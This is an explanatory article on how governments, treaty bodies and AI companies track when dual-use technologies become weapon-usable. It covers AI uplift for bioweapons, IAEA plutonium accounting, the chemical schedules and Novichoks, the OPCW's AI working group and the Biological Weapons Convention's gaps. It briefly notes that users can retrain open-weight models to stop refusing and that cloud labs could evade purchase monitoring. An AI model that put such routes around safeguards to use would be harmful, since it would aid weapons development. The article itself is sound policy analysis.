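# Tracking when an emerging technology becomes usable as a weapon

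## What it means for a technology to become usable as a weapon

A dual-use technology can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Companies that make DNA to order supply vaccine researchers, and could unknowingly supply someone who wants to rebuild a dangerous virus. Artificial intelligence (AI) is also dual-use, since a model that helps a biologist or a programmer with legitimate work can help someone else with an attack. Governments, treaty bodies and companies try to notice when such a technology becomes good enough to help make a weapon or to act as one. Their methods vary widely between fields, and in some fields no one is responsible for doing this.

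### Dual use

In *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026) could trace the term "dual-use" back only to 1993. ORF Middle East, a think tank, points to a report from that year on weapons of mass destruction by the US Office of Technology Assessment. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens note that dual use itself is older, since medieval bowmen used their bows for both hunting and war.

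Definitions of dual-use have since drifted. European Union export law defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, that have both civil and military uses, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*. In biology, concern has shifted from equipment to research itself, as *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* illustrates with an influential 2004 American report. Major regulators also differ on whether to use the term for AI. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* notes that the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, applied "dual-use" to powerful general-purpose models, while the EU's AI Act does not. Distinguishing peaceful from hostile uses works better than distinguishing civil from military ones, because a civil-or-military test misclassifies both a terrorist cell, which is not a military, and an army laboratory that develops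 vaccines, which is not a weapons programme.

The label "dual-use" is of little help, because it applies even to steel. The important question is whether a technology gives weapons-relevant capability, meaning an ability that would materially help a given kind of actor to make or use a weapon. Most of the difficulty in answering it comes from having to specify the kind of actor.

### Usable by whom

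An AI model that explains standard laboratory methods clearly gives a state weapons programme almost nothing, because the programme already employs people who know those methods. A small group with two trained biologists and no virologist may get exactly the knowledge it lacked. A lone novice, someone with little or no training in the relevant science, learns a great deal but still has no laboratory, materials or practice.

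*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes roughly how the gains from AI differ between actors. Lone actors gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment to turn information into a working capability. States gain less relative to what they could already do, though a modest gain may matter more for them because they can combine it with specialists, private data and good infrastructure. Insiders are hard to classify because their authorised access to a laboratory lets them bypass many of the checks that stop everyone else.

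Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better people do at a task with a technology than with what they already had, so uplift depends on the starting point as much as on the technology. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a tool raises a novice's chance of success from one in ten thousand to two in ten thousand, and a state laboratory's from 60 to 70 per cent. The novice's chance has doubled and the state's has risen by only a sixth, but the state's gain in percentage points is a thousand times larger. Which gain should worry a government more depends on how many novices and how many states would try, and this can't be determined by measuring the tool.

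Whether a technology is usable as a weapon also depends on who has access to it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a model at the frontier one year is ordinary the next. Companies that keep such a model closed, on their own servers, can monitor how people use it, refuse requests and close accounts. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its developer has released its parameters, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does. The developer cannot see what users do with it, and users can train it to stop refusing requests. The best open-weight models are months behind the best closed ones, so an ability that only a company's approved customers have today may reach everyone else fairly soon.

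AI companies have had to consider who could use a technology as a weapon when writing their safety policies. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected every description of a potential attacker from the policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Amazon's policy describes "a non-subject matter expert". OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, which is more expertise than the word usually implies. For cyber attacks, Magic, a smaller developer, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars of computing. Other policies say only "well-resourced" or "low-skilled", and four of the twelve describe no actor at all. The same test result could therefore cross the threshold under one policy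 but not under another. Zhang proposes stating six things about the assumed attacker before any test begins: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

### From knowledge to harm

To turn knowledge into harm, an attacker needs an idea of what to make, a design that would work, materials and equipment, a way to produce enough of the thing at adequate quality, and a means of delivering it to a target. The attacker must complete every step, so the main constraint is the hardest one they have left. Progress on a step that was already easy changes nothing, but an advance that looks minor to a scientist could change a great deal if it helps with the one step that held everybody up.

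Chan and colleagues recount a case from drug discovery that shows how uneven progress can be. Researchers took an AI model for finding medicines and used it to look for toxic molecules instead. Within hours it had produced tens of thousands of candidates, some of them known agents and some new. This was rapid progress on design, but it brought no progress on materials, production or delivery. Chan and colleagues likewise treat predicting what a protein does, designing one that works, writing a whole genome, building a viable organism and building one with hazardous properties as distinct technical achievements. As of September 2026, they knew of no published study that had gone from an AI design to a novel human pathogen validated in the laboratory.

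Because of such obstacles, some experts doubt that better information makes much difference to beginners. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, lists equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures among the remaining barriers. In a cyber attack, by contrast, the design, the product and the means of delivery are all largely software, so an AI model that writes good attack code provides much more of what an attacker needs.

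One barrier that is hard to see from outside is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not convey. Examples include recognising healthy cells and keeping a culture free of contamination. Repeating the published synthesis of poliovirus is slow and difficult even for virologists who know the system, according to interviews with the scientists who did it, cited in *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion*. In a laboratory trial with novices, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows technique better than text does. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* treats the idea that biology is becoming easy for anyone as a myth of policy debate.

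Chan and colleagues report a recent analysis that calls the tacit-knowledge barrier overstated, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a test in which one OpenAI model beat 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. That result shows that text can convey some of what people took for tacit knowledge. But working out on paper why an experiment failed is a different skill from carrying it out, and only trials in real laboratories provide evidence about the second.

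### Capability, intent and what the treaties ban

A threat requires both the capability to do harm and the intent to do it. Tracking a technology concerns only capability, which at least leaves physical traces.

Intent often leaves no visible evidence. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that general-purpose AI makes intent even harder to detect, because civilian models are so easy to convert to military use. The computing power that a state sets aside for climate modelling would work equally well for simulating a war. A rival that sees the data centre being built can tell that the state will be capable of more, but learns almost nothing about what the state intends to do with it.

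Tracking a technology also differs from verifying that a state obeys a treaty, because verification examines a particular state and its facilities, while tracking assesses what anyone could now do. *Science and Technology and their Impacts on the Biological and Toxin Weapons* (Hart and Trapp, 2011) distinguishes checking whether members comply from assessing the scientific trends that could let a state break out of a treaty quickly. Even if every government kept its word, someone would still have to track the science because terrorists could use it. Tracking also would not reveal a government's cheating if it used decades-old methods, as it may.

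The drafters of the biological and chemical weapons treaties chose not to set a technical line that trackers could watch. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans biological agents and toxins whenever their type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It has 189 member states, according to the page *Biological Weapons Convention* from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 works in the same way. Under Article II, in the text from the OPCW, the organisation that implements the convention, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not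 rely on toxicity, and law enforcement. The convention's lists of chemicals guide inspection and do not define the weapon.

Under what lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, the treaty bans items by the purpose people hold them for, not by what they are. This keeps the ban from going out of date. As *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) points out, the 1972 text would already cover a pathogen that an AI model designed next year. However, no potency, genetic sequence or production rate marks the point where lawful becomes unlawful. The chlorine that a waterworks uses as a disinfectant becomes a weapon when someone puts it in a shell. The clause on types and quantities comes closest to a measurable test, but an amount that is suspicious for a small clinic may be normal for a vaccine factory.

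Bijl and colleagues think malicious intent is practically impossible to prove, and they want assessors to grade laboratories instead on things they can observe: technical risk, oversight, negligence and openness. They concede that this would give a careless laboratory and a hostile one fairly similar marks.

### What a tracking system needs

The treaties don't specify when a technology becomes usable as a weapon, so anyone who wants a warning has to build a system to provide it. The system needs five parts: an indicator, meaning an observable sign of weapons-relevant capability; someone in a position to observe it; a way of judging what the observation means; a threshold at which that judgement becomes a warning; and a recipient who is able to act.

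DNA order screening is a small example in which all five parts are present and connected, though it monitors customers rather than a technology. The indicator is the sequence a customer orders, which the company sees because it receives the order. Software assesses the sequence by comparing it with a database of dangerous organisms, and the threshold is a close enough match. The company is also the recipient of the result, and it can refuse to ship. ORF Middle East notes a weakness in this system, which is that people disagree about which sequences should count as being of concern.

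Different people usually hold the evidence that a technology is becoming dangerous and the power to act on it. An AI company may have the test results while only a government can act on them, or scientists may see an advance coming and have nobody to tell. The Centre for Future Generations describes a proposal for AI in the United States that would connect those who assess models with those who defend against dangerous abilities, through a body that passes findings between them. It adds that it remains unclear which organisations should be responsible for which risks. The indicator may also be a proxy, used because the danger itself cannot be measured. No one can ethically test whether a novice could make a biological weapon, so researchers test whether a novice can do something harmless that resembles part of the process.

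A tracking system can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing the point at which a technology becomes usable as a weapon. False alarms delay medicine and research, and in computer security they deprive defenders of the flaw-finding tools that defenders and attackers both need. They can also be dangerous between states. Hickey's central worry is that one government will mistake another's civilian AI for military AI and escalate. Repeated false alarms may also lead recipients to ignore later warnings.

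The point at which a technology becomes usable as a weapon can go unnoticed for a long time. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme, much of it through a network called Biopreparat, after joining the treaty that banned such weapons. *Nuclear blindness* records that the United States and Britain were still openly challenging Russia about the programme in 1993, eighteen years after the treaty came into force and a year after a former senior deputy director of Biopreparat defected. The case suggests how much can stay hidden, although the failure was in catching a cheating state rather than in following the science.

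Moving the threshold to miss fewer crossings causes more false alarms, and only a better indicator reduces both. Where to set it depends on how much harm each error does. If a missed crossing would do a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, and precautions would prevent that harm, then precautions are worth taking once the chance of a real crossing exceeds about one in a hundred. Several AI companies reasoned somewhat like this in 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

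Timing makes the choice harder, a problem David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and now called Collingridge's dilemma. Early in a technology's life, control is easy because few people depend on it and its design can still change, but nobody yet knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around it, and control is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was the car. An early British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

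Collingridge advised preferring decisions that remain easy to reverse. Publishing the weights of an AI model is about as irreversible as a decision can be because, as Zhang stresses, no one can recall the copies. A company that holds a model back can still release it after another month of testing. A warning that arrives after publication can only help defenders prepare.

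## Counting material and listing chemicals: how nuclear, missile and chemical controls set a line

Tracking works best for nuclear weapons. Every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes a large and expensive plant. Physicists have known roughly how a simple bomb works since the 1940s, so the main obstacle for a state that wants one is getting the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore counts it. Countries that joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept the agency's safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

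### A bomb's worth of material

The IAEA measures nuclear material against a "significant quantity", which its safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, it is 25 kg of that isotope. For less enriched uranium, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because a bomb-maker would first have to enrich the material further. These amounts include an allowance for material lost in manufacturing.

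The agency also has goals for how quickly it should detect a loss, since detection helps only if it happens before the bomb exists. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) lists these goals as one month for separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials inside spent reactor fuel, and a year for uranium that still needs enriching. They roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts, pessimistically assuming it had already built and tested everything else. The agency may allow itself longer in a country where it has found no sign of hidden nuclear work.

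An advisory group of experts proposed these numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections. Cochran, who wrote for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thinks the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high. Cochran also finds the one-month goal odd. A month is longer than the seven to ten days the agency estimates a prepared state would need to shape plutonium metal into components, but far too short for inspectors to report to the agency's board, the board to report to the UN Security Council, and diplomats to respond.

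### When the books do not balance

To find out whether material has gone, the agency uses something close to a financial audit. The operator of a plant adds what came in to the opening stock and subtracts what went out, which gives the amount that ought to be there. Staff then measure what is there. The difference has the official name "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − removals) − closing stock

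The gap between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material should be zero at an ordinary power station, because the fuel comes in assemblies that an inspector can count. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel and separates out the plutonium, handles liquids and powders. Some of the plutonium sticks to the equipment, some goes out with the waste, and every measurement is slightly wrong. A gap is normal there, and the inspector has to decide how large a gap is too large.

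The reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in northern Japan could separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, according to the *Study on Japan's Nuclear Materials*. The IAEA glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1 per cent in the yearly balance for plants of this type. One per cent of 8 tonnes is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kg. If inspectors raised the alarm at a gap of 8 kg, they would raise it in about 46 per cent of years with no loss, and would still miss half of all real losses of that size. To reduce false alarms to the 5 per cent that the agency's advisers recommended, they would have to raise the threshold to 1.645 standard deviations, about 132 kg. A loss of 8 kg would then trigger the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for no loss at all. To have a 95 per cent chance of being detected,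 a loss would have to be a further 1.645 standard deviations above the threshold, or about 263 kg in total, which is enough plutonium for more than thirty bombs.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this calculation for Rokkasho in 1990 with slightly different inputs and got 246 kg. Lyman (2005) revisited it in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* and found that the expected uncertainty was still 1 per cent. For a time the agency used a relaxed goal based on what instruments could detect. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) object in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that this lowered the standard until existing safeguards could meet it.

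Taking stock more often would help a good deal. Over one week the same plant handles about 154 kg, so a 1 per cent error is only 1.5 kg, and by the same arithmetic a sudden loss of about 5 kg would be detectable. But a full stocktake of a large plant takes about a week, so operators have to estimate what is in the pipes while the plant runs, which brings back some of the error. A loss spread over many months is also harder to see in weekly figures than a sudden one.

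Real plants have produced large gaps. At a fuel factory in Tokai, also in Japan, the gap had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. Most of it was probably powder stuck inside the sealed boxes where staff handled the material, but instruments could not measure it in place precisely enough to rule out the loss of a bomb's worth. The operator resisted opening the boxes until a campaign group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment, and in November 1996 announced that the gap was below 10 kg.

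The discrepancy at the Tokai reprocessing plant was bigger. In January 2003 the Japanese government said the plant had yielded 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977. In April it cut the figure to 59 kg, blamed a calculation error and ruled out any removal, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). The rest had supposedly gone into waste or decayed into another element. Lyman wondered how anyone could know these amounts so exactly, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's director general, remained confident that nobody had diverted any material, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. When Sellafield in England could not account for nearly 30 kg, the UK Atomic Energy Authority likewise told reporters that there was no evidence of a real loss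 and that the amount was "within international standards", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plant Can’t Account for 66 Pounds of Plutonium*.

These reassurances may well be correct. But a successful theft would also leave a gap within the expected error, so the accounts can't show whether one occurred.

Sellafield did have one real loss, though it was not a theft. In 2005 the public learned that a broken pipe at Thorp, a reprocessing plant on the site, had leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The plant's safeguards staff caught the first sign of trouble, a discrepancy in the material accounts, while several safety indicators were malfunctioning. But the leak had begun about eight months earlier, and the goal is to detect a loss of plutonium within one month.

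### What inspectors add to the accounts

The IAEA answers its critics by saying that it does not rely on accounting records alone. It also puts seals on tanks and cameras over fuel ponds, which anyone removing material would have to get past. It has also become less dependent on operators. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes the agency's first inspections of a reprocessing plant, at West Valley, New York, in 1969, where inspectors mostly watched the staff take measurements and copied down the readings. Inspectors later sent samples to the agency's own laboratory, and at a German plant that ran until 1990 they were on duty or on call day and night.

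The agency also assesses the country as a whole. Stolen plutonium has to be made into a weapon somewhere, and the agency began looking harder for such places after inspectors found undeclared nuclear work in some countries in the early 1990s. The Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement the agency introduced in 1997, gives inspectors more information and wider access. If a state has accepted the protocol and the agency finds no sign of hidden material or activity, the agency may draw the "broader conclusion" that everything nuclear in the country is peaceful. It can then relax some checks at declared plants.

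Kuperman and colleagues welcome the search for hidden sites but not fewer checks at reprocessing plants. These plants are full of pipes, valves and tanks, and cameras and seals cannot cover much of this equipment. Fewer checks are safe only if the agency can find every secret workshop in the country and be sure that nobody sends the material abroad. They doubt it can do either. Lyman adds that the designers of Rokkasho's safeguards credited their success mainly to full cooperation between the agency, the state and the operator, which a government planning a bomb would not offer.

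The agency has the stronger argument in one respect. A government that took 8 kg from Rokkasho would be much more likely to be caught than the 6 per cent chance of an alarm suggests, because it would also have to deceive the cameras and hide a weapons workshop. But the accounting has a known error rate, and no comparable figure exists for the chance of finding a secret workshop. The final judgement therefore depends partly on how far inspectors trust the country, even for the material that is easiest to count.

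### Missile ranges and export lists

Inspectors can count only what they have access to, but export controls apply earlier, to the equipment a country would need before it had anything to count. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting states, keeps two lists, described in the IAEA glossary. One covers nuclear material and specially designed plant, which members export only under safeguards. The other covers dual-use items that could make a major contribution to a bomb or to nuclear work outside safeguards.

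The line for missiles is simpler. Seven industrial powers set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Members agreed on a strong presumption against exporting any complete rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kg at least 300 km. The weight was an estimate for a new nuclear state's first, crude warhead, and the distance suited wars between close neighbours. The regime is an understanding, not a treaty. It has no inspectors, and each government decides on its own export licences.

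The line is workable because engineers can calculate range and payload from a rocket's size, fuel and engines. They can also account for the trade-off between range and payload. A missile advertised at 280 km with a heavy load will fly further with a lighter one, and members are supposed to judge it by what it could do. The line applies whatever the rocket's purpose, so it covers satellite launchers as well as weapons.

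The line has become less suitable over time, though. Chemical and biological payloads can be lighter than an early nuclear warhead, so in the early 1990s the members extended their guidelines to missiles meant for those weapons too. The cheap attack drones that Russia has launched at Ukraine by the thousand fly much further than 300 km but carry perhaps 50 kg, well under 500 kg, so they fall under the regime's looser controls. Large surveillance drones fell under the strict controls, which annoyed companies that wanted to sell them. In 2020 the United States decided on its own to stop applying the presumption of denial to those that fly slower than 800 km/h.

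The broadest of these lists belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which 42 states use to coordinate exports of conventional arms and dual-use technology. Many of its entries set numerical thresholds, such as how accurately a machine tool can cut. Members propose changes, their experts debate the wording, and the members meet each December to adopt the changes they all accept. Governments then write these changes into their own law. This process can keep a list reasonably current as long as the members have roughly the same aims.

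Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and any member can block a change. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the group has agreed on little of importance. In September 2024 the United States imposed its own controls on quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking equipment, with easier terms for countries that had adopted equivalent rules. Several allies had already done so, and the European Union followed in 2025. Exporters in these countries now face roughly the list Wassenaar would have adopted, but it no longer binds everyone who makes the goods.

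The arrangement's members had trouble with software well before that. In 2013 they added "intrusion software" to the list, hoping to restrict the sale of spying tools to repressive governments. Security researchers pointed out that the wording also covered the tools and reports they exchange across borders to fix flaws. The members revised the entry in 2017, and the United States put its version into law only in 2021. Officials can argue about how many thousandths of a millimetre should count for a machine tool, but they struggled to define intrusion software at all without including the defences against it.

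### Scheduled chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what governments must declare and where inspectors go. Schedule 1 holds nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. A country may have no more than a tonne of these altogether, and a research or medical laboratory that makes less than 100 g a year need not declare it. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and plants must declare them above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical. The threshold for Schedule 3 chemicals is 30 tonnes a year. These include phosgene, a First World War poison gas that industry now uses to make plastics. Governments must also declare plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals.

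These quantities are a compromise between the danger of a chemical and the work of monitoring it. A few kilograms of a nerve agent could kill many people, while a 30-tonne limit for phosgene leaves out much small-scale use. Lower limits would give inspectors far more paperwork about harmless activity.

A list also contains only the chemicals its drafters knew about and were willing to name. Soviet chemists developed the nerve agents known as Novichoks from the 1970s onwards. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the programme, disclosed their existence in the Russian press in 1992 and later published a book about them. The convention opened for signature after his disclosure, but its schedules left the agents out. In the early 2010s the Scientific Advisory Board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) noted the reports but said it had too little information to comment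 on whether the agents existed. Governments that knew more had a reason to keep quiet, because adding a poison to a public list also draws attention to it.

In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after handling a discarded bottle of the agent. In November 2019 the convention's members agreed to extend Schedule 1, their first change to the schedules. The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack and 28 years after Mirzayanov's disclosure.

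Two months later someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW's laboratories found a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the schedule. Using it was still illegal, as the Salisbury attack had been, because the ban depends on purpose. But the gap in the list affects routine declarations and inspections, which are the part of the system that might give a warning beforehand.

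### The OPCW examines AI

The OPCW looks ahead through its Scientific Advisory Board, a standing group of independent experts who report on developments that could affect the convention. The board began noting the growth of chemical databases in 2012, and in 2018 it recommended that the organisation keep assessing AI. In July 2024 the director-general announced a temporary working group on AI. Biology has no equivalent of the board, although governments have proposed one.

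The group's term ran from 1 January to 31 December 2025. Its 15 members came from 14 countries and worked in universities, the chemical and technology industries and the board. They met twice in The Hague and once in Shanghai, held online meetings every other week, and heard 26 presentations. Their report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared in March 2026 with 16 recommendations.

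Four subgroups split the work, which covered software that plans how to make a molecule, automated laboratories, the organisation's own data, the prediction of chemical properties, detection methods and the training of inspectors. The planning software works backwards from a desired molecule to simpler ingredients. The group notes that making a nerve agent used to require long practical experience, as well as ingredients and equipment that were hard to get. Software can now help with choosing a route and suitable conditions, which lowers one of those barriers. The report bases this on published reviews and on the 2022 experiment in which a drug-discovery model generated toxic molecules. These sources are better evidence of what such tools could do than of how much they would help a particular attacker.

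The report's discussion of laboratories matters most for tracking. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet, robots carry out the work at the provider's site, and the results come back as data. The report cites a study by RAND, an American research institute, that identified 15 organisations running cloud laboratories. In a self-driving laboratory, software also uses the last result to decide which experiment to do next. Most self-driving laboratories are still in advanced research centres, but manufacturers are making the equipment more standardised and easier to combine.

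Chemical controls have long relied on monitoring purchases, because someone planning to make a weapon has to buy ingredients and equipment, and a supplier or customs officer may notice. With a planning program and a cloud laboratory, a customer could in principle have a complex molecule designed and made without buying or handling any of the ingredients. The provider would buy them, and a busy laboratory orders many chemicals for legitimate reasons. The OPCW group therefore warns that monitoring purchases "may provide only a partial picture". *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides by Hotchkiss and Mousannif, the board's secretary and the group's vice-chair, makes the same point about automation and "traditional indicators".

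The physical bottleneck has not yet gone, but it has moved to cloud laboratories. A cloud laboratory still needs the ingredients, and the company that runs it could check customers, refuse orders and keep a complete record of each experiment. Fifteen organisations are few enough to visit. A cloud laboratory might therefore be easier to monitor than a rented room with second-hand glassware, provided that the companies do check and that somebody has the right to question them. Self-driving equipment that a group can buy and run itself would be harder to monitor, since no outside company would see the work.

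The group's section on misuse indicators follows from this shift towards digital evidence. It suggests four kinds of warning sign:

- requests that involve listed or highly toxic chemicals and have no legitimate purpose
- risky requests to a design or planning program that a user keeps repeating or escalating
- the use of anonymous or disguised connections for sensitive work
- rapid work on new ingredients or intermediate chemicals for which there is no clear commercial or scientific reason

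These four items are vaguer than a measure like 8 kg of plutonium because none comes with a number. Two of them depend on whether the user has a good reason, a judgement about purpose that the schedules were meant to spare inspectors. A researcher developing an antidote to nerve agents would set off the first and perhaps the last. Software companies and laboratories, not the OPCW, would hold the evidence, and there may be no records to examine when people download programs and run them on their own computers. The group treats its list as a beginning and wants the organisation to develop it in workshops with experts from member states.

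Three of its recommendations concern monitoring the technology itself. Under recommendation 1, the OPCW would keep monitoring AI after the group disbands, through regular staff assessments, expert meetings or new groups of the advisory board. Under recommendation 2, it would formally monitor automated laboratories by talking to the leading developers and running exercises on realistic uses, with particular attention to how far the laboratories reduce the need for human skill. Under recommendation 4, it would keep an up-to-date list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis and warn them about the risks, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check.

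These measures are sensible and cheap, but they would only raise awareness. The group sets no level of automation or software ability at which the OPCW should act, and it acknowledges that the organisation has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. A company on the list could ignore the warning. Seven of the 16 recommendations are about the organisation's own software, staff and training.

Some of that internal work is overdue. Around 90 countries send in declarations, which range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of these countries use non-standard formats, including handwriting, and staff type in their data by hand. The organisation lacks the structured records it would need to search for odd patterns. Better records would also make it easier to compare what one country says it exported with what another says it imported, which is the closest chemical equivalent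 to the nuclear balance sheet.

AI might also shorten delays like the one the Novichoks exposed. The group notes that thousands of chemicals resembling known agents may be about as deadly yet fall outside current controls. It recommends exploring AI tools to map these chemicals and search for ways to make known agents from unlisted ingredients, so that the OPCW could prepare before an attack. Anyone who made such a map would have to guard it carefully, because it would be just as useful to an attacker.

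### Why software is harder to count

All these controls depend on something physical that is hard to get or hard to hide. Kuperman and colleagues counted only about 25 civilian plants in the world that enriched uranium, separated plutonium or made fuel from it. A large missile needs test flights that other countries can see, and making 30 tonnes of phosgene requires a factory. The lines are partly arbitrary, and at a plant like Rokkasho the measurements are too imprecise to show whether the line has been crossed. But inspectors still know what to measure and where.

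An audit can reveal a theft of plutonium because the stolen material is missing from the plant. When somebody copies an AI model, the original stays in place, so an audit would find nothing missing. The thief can then make a thousand more copies almost for free, and none of them has to pass through customs. There is also no agreed amount of software that is enough for a weapon. A small program may be more dangerous than a large one, and a program's abilities can change when users retrain it or connect it to other tools. The scarce, countable things in AI are the specialised chips and the electricity that developers use to train the largest models.

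## Why the Biological Weapons Convention has no body that tracks science

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has four full-time staff in Geneva. It has no inspectors to visit laboratories and no expert body to tell its members when an advance in biology has made a weapon easier to produce. The treaty on chemical weapons has inspectors, compulsory declarations and a standing board of scientists. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, raised both gaps in the biological treaty in a video message to its members on 7 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The members have been negotiating over a scientific advisory body since 2023.

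### Reviews every five years

Article XII of the treaty required members to hold a conference five years after it came into force, to review how the treaty was working and take account of new science. Members have held more of these conferences since, roughly every five years. Governments submit papers on recent advances, and if the conference agrees on a final declaration, the declaration usually confirms that the ban covers those advances.

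That settles a legal question that was never much in doubt, because the treaty bans agents by purpose. The conferences have no good way of answering the practical question of whether a small group could now make something it could not have made five years earlier. They also have to divide their time between science and other subjects. At the meeting that prepared the 2022 conference, governments submitted 12 working papers, and the summary by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists science and technology alongside assistance, national laws, investigations and several other subjects.

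Members have tried meeting about science between the conferences. In 2019 their experts discussed it for two days, 31 July and 2 August. The BWC Meeting of Experts' *Report of the 2019 Meeting of Experts* (2019) is a factual record of what delegations said, but nobody at the meeting had the job of working out which of them were right.

The convention's Implementation Support Unit in Geneva has four staff. Member states created it in 2006 with three posts and added the fourth for 2023 to 2027 only. The unit organises meetings and collects the forms in which governments describe their laboratories and unusual disease outbreaks. It has no mandate to make its own assessments of science.

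Five years is a long interval between review conferences. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the third day of the last one, and the next is due in 2027.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

The convention came close to having its own organisation. In 1994 its members set up a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, which drafted a protocol on verification. Under it, governments would have declared their most relevant facilities, received visits and accepted investigations of suspected breaches. A new international organisation would have run the system. *Article IX*, a paper by Kenyon, Pearson and Sims on the planned organisation, described "a clear political will" to finish the protocol before the 2001 review conference.

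In July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol. Its negotiators argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes the convention as "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings" and says there has been little progress on verification since 2001.

The American objection had some force. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Environment and Biosecurity* points out that work on a weapon often looks the same as legitimate research and that a laboratory can clean up the evidence. But the collapse affected more than inspections. Although governments had not rejected the idea of tracking science, they lost the institution that would most naturally have done it. A permanent organisation would have had room for a science board, as the chemical weapons organisation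 does.

In 2021 the United States, through Bonnie Jenkins, then an under secretary of state, proposed a new working group, according to CBW Events, a project that reports on the treaty's meetings. The 2022 review conference agreed to create one. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided, later said the aim had been to break a 21-year deadlock. The conference gave the group seven subjects, from verification to finance, and asked it to design two mechanisms, one to review science and advise members on it, and another to help countries gain access to biotechnology for peaceful use. The group could meet for 15 days a year from 2023 to 2026 and had to decide everything by consensus. It was supposed to finish by the end of 2025 if it could, but it did not.

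Scientists also held a trial run of an advisory body in Trieste, Italy, in 2024. A trial like this can test whether experts from different countries could write a useful report together, but not whether governments would let them.

### What the draft would create

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) gives the fullest public description of the mechanism. The chair submitted the draft in October 2025, and negotiators have amended it since. The mechanism combines two rival ideas for a science body, one a forum in which every country has a seat and the other a small committee chosen for expertise.

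Each of the treaty's 189 members could nominate one expert to the forum, called the Review Group. The group would meet in Geneva for four days a year to discuss topics that governments had assigned. Under the October draft, it would adopt a broad annual review by consensus and include any minority views.

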